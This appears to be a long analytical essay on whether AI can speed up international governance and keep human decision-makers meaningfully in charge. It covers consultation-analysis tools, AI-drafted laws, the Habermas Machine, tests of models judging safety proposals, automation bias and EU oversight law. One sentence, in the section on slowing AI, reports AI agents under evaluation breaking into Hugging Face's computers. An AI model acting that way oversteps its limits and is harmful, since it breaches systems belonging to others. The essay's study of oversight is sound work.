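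Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their changes to the rest had a negligible effect on which themes ranked highest. These results may somewhat overstate the tool's accuracy, since reviewers who start from its labels might accept some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Other British trials found large savings:

- Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI. In its first trial, it cut the analysis of planning responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the housing ministry.
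- The Department for Transport's tool has analysed 200,000 responses. The *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation* estimates that it saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, at a quality comparable to human experts.

PlanAI made the analysis about 70 times faster, but the transport department's estimate is more useful for planning because it covers the whole job. Officials still have to check the themes, think about them and write a reply. *Consult*, the technology department's (DSIT's) paper on the tool, describes the output as a first stage that civil servants follow with in-depth analysis.

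No public evidence shows that UN staff used AI on the more than 1,500 submissions to the 2026 Global Dialogue. The British results suggest that they could have, with some caution. The transport department's 200,000 responses averaged only about 40 words each, but a submission from a government or university is probably much longer and harder to reduce to a few labels. If reviewers had to correct the same share as in Scotland, they would change the labels on about 600 of the 1,500 submissions.

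The bigger problem is that ranking themes by how common they are is less useful in diplomacy. A ministry consulting the public on cosmetic procedures reasonably wants to know which concerns are most common. But in a UN negotiation that works by consensus, one government's objection can matter more than the same request from 300 companies. A tool could rank every theme correctly and still put the objection that later blocks an agreement near the bottom.

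UN staff could largely avoid this by reading the governments' submissions themselves. If all 193 member states sent one and each took half an hour to read, one person would need about 13 working days. AI could then sort the other 1,300 or so submissions.

### When the summary itself needs approval

For some international bodies, agreeing on a summary is part of the political work. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) consider this problem for the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*. All four hold positions in the IPCC. More than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers worked on its last assessment, and the full report runs to about 8,000 pages. A language model seems well suited to work on that scale.

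But the IPCC also exists to give governments an account of the science that they have all accepted. Once they have approved the summary, they rarely dispute it in climate negotiations. Buck and colleagues warn that AI might summarise the literature very well but undermine this political function.

Their four scenarios for the years to 2030 vary in how much of the work AI does and how far people trust it:

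| | People trust AI | People distrust AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does much of the work** | *Rise of the agents*: AI agents search the literature and update draft chapters, while authors check them | *Public backlash*: any use of AI damages the report's credibility, and author teams split over it |
| **Humans do most of the work** | *Superior truth machine*: outside groups publish rival AI-written assessments | *Anticipatory resistance*: authors struggle with a flood of papers but avoid the tools that could help |

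These thought experiments can show what might go wrong but not how likely it is. The "superior truth machine" is the most relevant to AI governance because it could happen even to a body that never adopted AI. A delegation that disliked the official report could ask a model to summarise the same studies and bring the result to the meeting. Delegates could then argue over every difference between the report and the summary, and the process might take longer than before.

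Banning AI tools might make the panel less representative. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a paper and 51% more to write one. AI translation could let more of them take part on equal terms.

Buck and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can give two officials different answers to the same question, which is awkward for a body that is meant to provide one shared account. I think this is a good reason for an international body to use AI before a text is approved rather than after. Experts can correct a draft summary and governments can approve one fixed text, but nobody can approve every answer a chatbot might give.

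### Drafting laws

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced an AI-based system for writing and updating its laws. It would connect legislation with court judgments and data from government services, track each law's effects and suggest changes. Officials projected that it could speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. The government expected the legislative cycle to shrink from months to weeks, with human legislators still approving and issuing the laws (UAE Government, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025).

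The government described the system in more detail in a January 2026 white paper. AI would assist legislators, and humans would make the decisions "at every critical point from data to decision" (UAE Government, 2026). This is close to Jia and Wang's division of labour. But the drafting model wasn't finished. At the World Economic Forum that month, the minister responsible, Maryam Al Hammadi, spoke of "the model that we are developing", as Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* reported.

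The emphasis had also changed, with one of the white paper's principles putting coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. That priority is sensible, because finding contradictions between existing laws would be valuable even if it saved no time. There seem to be no published measurements of the system's speed or quality, so the 70% figure remains a projection. Even if confirmed, it would be weak evidence about treaties, since the Emirates don't have to persuade a rival state to accept their laws.

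In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to one attendee. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

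Zerzan argued that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, which is less than a thousandth of his 30-day target. The rest of the time would go to deciding what the rule should do, checking it against the evidence and existing law, and getting officials to agree. The target could be realistic only if those steps also became much faster or staff skipped some of them.

The demonstration also showed that a document can look complete without being useful. Gemini produced what looked like a formal notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. Treaties have a similar structure, with a preamble about shared hopes followed by articles that create obligations. A language model can easily imitate a preamble, but an error in an article could exempt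 systems the treaty was meant to cover.

Staff were alarmed because the department's rules protect against plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to giving the work to a high-school intern. The department had also lost more than 100 lawyers since January 2025, which left fewer people to catch mistakes. Models newer than the one in the demonstration would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

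#### What happened to the plan

A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished. No one has publicly reported what became of that rule, so nobody outside the department can compare the AI draft with the final version.

Other agencies have adopted related tools. The Treasury reported one that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). But much of the known use is closer to Consult. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Department of Transportation was using AI agents to categorise public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a tool to judge whether each commenter supported a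 proposed rule.

American law requires agencies to show that they reached a rule through reasoned decision-making, which is hard if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its conclusions. A rule drafted faster with AI can therefore take longer overall if it loses in court. Suppose AI saves six months of drafting, but a court defeat would delay the rule by two years. The agency loses time on average if using AI raises the chance of defeat by more than 25 percentage points.

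Courts rarely review international drafts, but a serious mistake in one can reopen a negotiation that everyone thought was over. Faster drafting also does not reduce the power over the agenda that comes from supplying the first text.

### Finding common ground

A draft that every side can accept is worth more to diplomats than one that is merely well written. The best-known attempt to produce such texts with AI is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions should rest on free and equal discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

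1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements and selects one in the same way.

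The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views also moved closer together, and agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

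The 56% preference is modest, but even matching human mediators would be useful, because software can serve hundreds of groups at once. However, the system doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told the Guardian that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement that affected them badly. She also noted that participants miss the chance to build empathy by explaining their feelings to each other.

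Garson's concern about minorities is even more serious for treaties, because a minority of one can often block them. Suppose the system predicts how strongly five states would support two texts, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a state rejects anything below 4:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text A** | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **Text B** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

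Text A wins a majority vote by four to one, but it fails under a consensus rule because state 5 rejects it. No state is enthusiastic about text B, but all five would sign it. A treaty version of the Habermas Machine could therefore rate each text by the score its least satisfied state gives it, and select the text with the highest rating.

That rule rewards exaggeration. If state 1 pretended that its support for text B was only 2, the system would look for a text more favourable to state 1. Participants in a study have little to gain from such tricks, but negotiators routinely bluff. They also follow instructions from their capitals, so a well-worded statement may persuade a diplomat without changing how they vote.

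The Habermas Machine is therefore more promising for groups of experts and citizens than for final bargaining between states. A scientific panel could use something like it to find wording that 40 members accept, since the members serve in a personal capacity and can change their minds.

### Judging which proposals are good

A proposal can be acceptable and still be bad. A secretariat with 40 suggested safeguards for AI agents would want to know which ones deserve scarce negotiating time. There is no large set of AI treaties with known results for testing this kind of judgement, but similar judgements have been tested in related fields.

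In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

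The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and most of the other models scored close to that. A model that guessed would reach 60% about once in 25 attempts, and the test covered 19 models, so even the best result could be partly luck.

Some of the errors would be worrying if a secretariat relied on these models. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right.

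In governance, whoever asks for advice would set the original question. If a ministry trying to stop fraud asks how to label AI-generated videos, a model with this bias might favour a neat labelling scheme over a proposal that explains why labels won't stop the fraud. An experienced adviser would sometimes tell the minister that the ministry had asked the wrong question.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Astra scored below chance, although it is one of the strongest public models at most other tasks. Two other new models scored near chance.

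#### How far to trust the test

Before the experts discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is little better than chance. Discussion didn't raise this figure overall, but among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Counting only pairs with large differences in score raised agreement further. The 77% figure therefore describes experts on relatively clear cases.

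The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour of discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that this was not enough time to form a considered opinion, which seems right to me. The test measures whether models share experts' first impressions, as revised after a short discussion, and not whether the research would have succeeded.

AI did much better in a different test. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields on qualities such as novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores (0.59) about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). The model matched the experts on every quality except soundness, meaning whether an idea would work. Soundness was also the hardest quality for the experts to agree on, and it matters most for a treaty safeguard.

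Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested AI models' judgement in political economy, which is closer to the work of governments. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These results fit a division of labour in which people choose the aims and AI works out how to achieve them. They provide less support for letting one model narrow 40 proposals down to five. It would be safer to have several models list the strengths and weaknesses of every proposal, comparing any pairs in both orders, and then have a group of experts discuss the proposals and choose. In TASTE, agreement was higher after discussion only where the researchers were strongly confident, so the experts should also record how confident they are in each judgement.

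### Where the months go

Jia and Wang's argument needs preparatory work to be a major cause of delay. The UN's recent work on AI provides a rough test, because each stage has a known date. A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue in September 2024, and the panel's first report and the first session of the Dialogue came in July 2026:

| Period | Months | What happened | Main kind of work |
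|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 11 | Governments negotiated the resolution that created both bodies | Politics |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 6 | The UN found candidates, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members | Politics and administration |
| February to July 2026 | 5 | The panel reviewed the evidence and wrote its report | Analysis |
| July 2026 to May 2027 | 10 | Governments wait for the next session of the Dialogue | Calendar |

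Analysis took 5 of the 22 months before the first report, or 23%. If AI had made that analysis instantaneous, the report would have arrived after 17 months. If, more realistically, AI had doubled the speed of analysis, the report would have arrived after 19.5 months.

This division is crude because negotiating a resolution includes drafting, and appointing a panel includes reading applications, so AI could have helped at those stages too. If six of the 17 political and administrative months were preparatory work, which is a generous assumption, AI could have assisted with 11 of the 22 months. Doing that work twice as fast would save five and a half months, a quarter of the total.

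Even that estimate is probably too high, because different kinds of work happen at the same time. The six-month consultation before the Geneva session ran alongside other preparations, so analysing its 1,500 submissions in an afternoon would not have brought the session forward unless the governments and everything else had also been ready.

The case that preparation causes much of the delay in creating new institutions is therefore weak. During the 11 months of negotiation, governments disagreed over how much control they should have over the panel and its experts, and a faster draft wouldn't have settled that disagreement.

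The case for using AI is stronger once an institution exists. The panel does not have to renegotiate its own creation each year, so reading and writing take up a larger share of its work. If an AI system cut the work on one of its thematic briefs from three months to one, governments would have two more months to react, since they would not have to wait for the next Dialogue to read it.

AI may also help more with technical standards, where Jia and Wang would start. The international testing network took 20 months from its creation to its first joint guidance. Much of that work concerned how to run and compare tests, which is more like engineering than bargaining. However, there is no public breakdown of the 20 months, and the network's members are mostly allies, so a standard between the United States and China would involve more politics.

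#### Could AI slow negotiations down?

Easier drafting could make the political stages longer. At present, a small delegation may propose no amendments because it has nobody to write them. If AI let each of 193 delegations submit ten, diplomats would have 1,930 amendments to discuss. At five minutes each, going through them once would take about 161 hours, or four working weeks.

AI could group similar amendments, but a government may care about the small difference between its wording and another government's. Zerzan called producing many rules quickly "flooding the zone". A country that wanted no agreement could use the same tactic to exhaust the other side.

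Using AI to make negotiations fairer can conflict with using it to make them faster. A longer negotiation may still be worthwhile if small delegations can finally defend their interests. Negotiators could limit the number of amendments per delegation, but they would first have to agree on the limit.

Some slowness is also deliberate. Ratification by a national parliament gives people who weren't in the negotiating room a chance to object. The European Union's governments and parliament chose to delay its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, and slow drafting was not the reason.

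### Speeding up governance or slowing down AI

How much this delay matters depends on how quickly AI changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capabilities. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to train its staff, change its procedures and settle who pays.

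If they are right, governments have more time than a chart of AI capabilities suggests, and could write rules about hiring, medicine or schools as organisations gradually adopt the technology. But Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend waiting. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their emphasis on institutions also fits the UN calendar, where better software would not have removed most of the delay.

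They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Results in this area are consistent with that. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can verify the proof, but the best models barely beat chance at choosing between safety proposals.

I find the argument much less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers were still under evaluation at OpenAI, and they could cause trouble without any hospital or ministry first reorganising to use them. For such risks, capability matters more than how fast organisations change, and a 22-month governance process may be far too slow.

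Jia and Wang want AI to help governance catch up. An alternative is to slow AI development so that governance has less to catch up with. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The doubling time of four to seven months that the UN panel cited for the length of AI's software tasks allows a rough comparison. If that rate held throughout the UN process, task length would grow by these factors before the first report:

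| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| **22 months, as happened** | 9 times | 45 times |
| **17 months, with instantaneous analysis** | 5 times | 19 times |
| **22 months, with AI progress at half speed** | 3 times | 7 times |

Halving the speed of AI progress would help more than making all the analysis instantaneous. This is only an illustration, since task length doesn't measure danger, and slower progress would also delay benefits such as new medicines. But it shows why faster analysis is a limited answer to rapid AI progress.

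Slowing AI would be harder to start than using AI assistance. Any secretariat could start using a tool like Consult next month without a rival's permission, while a company or country that slows down alone may fear that others will overtake it. An international slowdown would need an agreement on what to limit and how to check compliance, and reaching one would involve the political stages that AI assistance shortens least. If the negotiations took 11 months, as they did for the UN resolution, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow another three- to sevenfold before the slowdown began.

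## Does the human who makes the final decision still decide?

Jia and Wang's division of labour keeps humans in charge only if the person who approves an AI system's work could realistically have rejected it. A minister who signs whatever the system produces has formal authority over the decision, but the outcome would be the same without the minister.

Suppose an official receives 400 incident reports that an AI system has flagged and ranked. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours, so an official with a free afternoon can read about 16. The official may also lack the technical knowledge to see that the system has misjudged one of them. If the office no longer employs anyone who can rank reports by hand, the official must use the system's ranking or have none. Officials also have a reason to defer to the system, because missing an accident is easier to defend if they followed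 the system than if they overruled it.

In the framework proposed by *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The framework should also include the overseer's willingness to intervene, because a person can spot an error, have the power to correct it and still decide that it is safer to go along.

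### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert, which is an error of omission. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice they should have trusted.

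Deferring to automated systems and rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to a faulty decision aid and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

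Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

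People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as introduce one, so these rates are better evidence of how much AI influences people than of how much harm it does.

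Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the public switched to its answer in about 18% of rounds and the cadets in about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train officials. However, the cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

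The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups reportedly rejected it in about 45% of all rounds, but judging by the number of rounds analyzed, that figure seems to include rounds in which people's first answer already matched the AI's. They had nothing to change in those rounds, so the 45% probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. For the same reason, the 18% and 8% probably understate how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice.

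### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as Jia and Wang propose.

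The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The first comparison matters most if a government has ruled out letting AI decide, because it then has to choose between assisted and unassisted people. The second is more relevant to whether human review improves the AI's work.

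The answer to that depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, human involvement made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from one study illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

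Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, are likely to be bad at noticing when the AI misjudges one.

This is awkward for human-AI co-governance because AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so adding a human presumably makes the results worse more often than it did then. A person who can correct a mediocre forecasting system may only add errors to an excellent one. But Jia and Wang's argument from accountability still holds even if human review slightly lowers accuracy.

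The results for drafting were somewhat better. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself was not significantly different from zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference.

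### Experiments with chatbots

Chatbots may be harder to resist than older decision aids because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

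PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Accuracy was about 46% without a chatbot, 71% when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. In the first of three experiments, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though it was wrong in about half the cases.

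On these figures, a chatbot that was right half the time would give an average accuracy of 51%, still above 46%. People would do as well with the chatbot as without it if it were right just 38% of the time. An organisation that measured only average accuracy could therefore conclude that the tool was helping, while its staff became much worse at the cases where their own judgement was most needed.

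Training professionals to work with AI helps but doesn't solve the problem. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) summarizes several studies. In one trial, teaching physicians about AI improved their diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. In another, physicians with AI training were 14 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave them confident but incorrect diagnoses.

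Long experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust.

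Doctors at work have done much better. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overruled an approved AI tool in about 2% of cases. When they did, they were right nearly nine times in ten, and they caught hundreds of blood clots that the tool had missed. The figures leave out any clots that both the tool and the radiologist missed, but they are strong evidence that expert review can be worthwhile.

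### When review adds errors

A reviewer can improve a system's work by catching its errors, or damage it by overruling correct outputs. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of the correct outputs. If every caught error gets a proper correction and every wrong overrule produces an error, the final error rate is:

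*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the system errs in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly overrules 6% of correct outputs. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.104, or 10.4%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 54, so the error rate is slightly higher with review than without it.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result:

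| Change to the example | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10.4% |
| Reviewer wrongly overrules 2% instead of 6% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors instead of 50% | 10% | 7.4% |
| System errs in 20% of cases | 20% | 14.8% |
| System errs in 2% of cases | 2% | 6.9% |

Review reduces errors only when *e* is greater than *w*/(*c* + *w*), which is 10.7% for the original reviewer. The same person therefore reduces errors when the AI system is poor but adds them when it is very good. An office that upgrades its AI without changing its review procedure could fall below that threshold without noticing.

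The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in diplomacy. Sending a good clause back for redrafting may cause a day's delay, while approving a bad one can bind states for decades. If a missed error does at least twice as much harm as a needless overrule, even the original reviewer is well worth having. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, similarly counts it as a success rather than a failure when the lead researcher refuses to publish because of a design flaw.

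Another improvement is to review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system marks the 20 outputs out of 100 that it rates as least certain, and these contain eight of the ten errors. The original reviewer would catch four of the eight and wrongly overrule fewer than one of the 12 correct outputs. The final error rate would be 6.7%, and the reviewer would check only a fifth as many outputs.

But errors that the system makes confidently would never reach a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight in public services depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, 17 jurisdictions met their target for accurate payments when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged. Adding ordinary review, which can also find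 errors in cases the AI didn't flag, raised the number to 24.

### From the laboratory to the negotiating table

Most of these experiments involve one person, a short task and a known right answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. There is no known right answer to how strict a treaty should be, so nobody could calculate *e*, *c* or *w* for most of a minister's decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes research on oversight for consisting largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, with little about how people oversee AI in their jobs.

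Ministers also have advisers, legal departments and weeks or months to consider a text, and other delegations have strong reasons to look for its flaws. A Chinese negotiator would probably examine an American AI system's draft much more carefully than a survey participant examines a chatbot's answer. This check weakens if all the delegations rely on the same summary, or on models that miss the same flaws.

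Other differences suggest that the experiments underestimate the problem. Researchers usually make the AI wrong in a third or half of cases so that they have enough mistakes to study. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An official who has seen 200 good summaries in a row may barely read the next one.

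The aircraft experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants always answered before they saw any advice. In governance, these errors may be the more serious problem, because nobody would see the reports that a system ranked too low.

It is hard to predict whether politicians would trust AI more or less than other people do. Penholders in the Security Council sometimes ignore good analysis for political reasons, and ministers could also reject an accurate warning because it was inconvenient. But a minister who wants to avoid blame might welcome advice that looks objective. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) identifies another risk, since a delegation sometimes does best to admit that nobody knows yet.

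The experiments therefore give no error rate for ministers, but they do show that giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee independent judgement, even when the person is an expert. Anyone who proposes human review for a task should have to show that it works for that task.

### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, goes further and argues that oversight rules can do harm. Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others emphasise human discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument is roughly as follows:

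1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. (Empirical.)
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight. (Empirical.)
3. Therefore, the condition makes an algorithm look safe without making it safe.
4. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore, governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main protection.

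Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's condition offers no real reassurance if it does.

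In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Requiring a human to check every match made it easier to keep using such an unreliable tool.

Later evidence supports the second premise in another setting. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). Oversight may fail even when the overseer pays attention, because they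 want something other than what the policy is meant to protect.

The second premise is still too strong as a general claim. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the radiologists who caught blood clots are an even clearer exception. A weaker premise, that governments shouldn't assume oversight works, is enough for most of his argument.

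That version applies to Jia and Wang. Suppose a secretariat wants to adopt a ranking tool that misses a fifth of serious incidents. Member states might reject the tool if it worked alone, but accept it once they hear that humans make all final decisions. Human review would not recover the missed incidents, because no human would see them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

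- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU postponed the start of these obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

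The AI Act names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Requiring overseers to be aware of the bias is a modest demand. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Article 14 deals with overseers' knowledge and their power to overrule the system, but an overseer with both can still have too little time, for example with 400 reports to read in an afternoon.

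Malaysia has proposed a right to human review. According to the World Economic Forum, the reviewer would need the authority and competence to overrule the machine. This would exclude a junior employee who can only confirm that the software ran properly. But Green notes that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it.

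Neither measure is aimed at diplomacy. The AI Act's high-risk list mostly concerns decisions about individuals and the safety of products and infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't cover a tool that drafts treaty clauses or ranks incident reports for the UN. An international body could adopt a similar measure, for example by letting any state demand that a qualified person reconsider a report the system ranked low. States would need to see the full ranking to use that right.

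### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice has the best experimental support of the remedies considered here. Green and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) both cite studies in which this improved decisions or reduced over-reliance. It does not eliminate over-reliance, however. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and members of the public still switched to the AI's answer in 18% of the rounds where that answer was wrong.

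It also takes time, which AI was supposed to save. An official could limit this to five hours by ranking only a random 20 of the 400 reports before opening the system's list. Large differences between the two rankings would be a reason to look further. Delegations could also write down what they want from an agreement before they read an AI draft.

Rival drafts address a different problem, the lack of alternatives. The case for them is based more on reasoning about agenda power than on experiments with officials. Several drafts from one model might all leave out the same option, so at least one should come from another developer's model or a human team.

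A secretariat can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in the text they check. Airports test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. A secretariat could put 40 known mistakes into AI summaries and count how many its staff find. If they found 20, the true catch rate would probably be between 35% and 65%, which is rough but much better than a guess. Someone would have to remove every planted mistake before the text reached a government.

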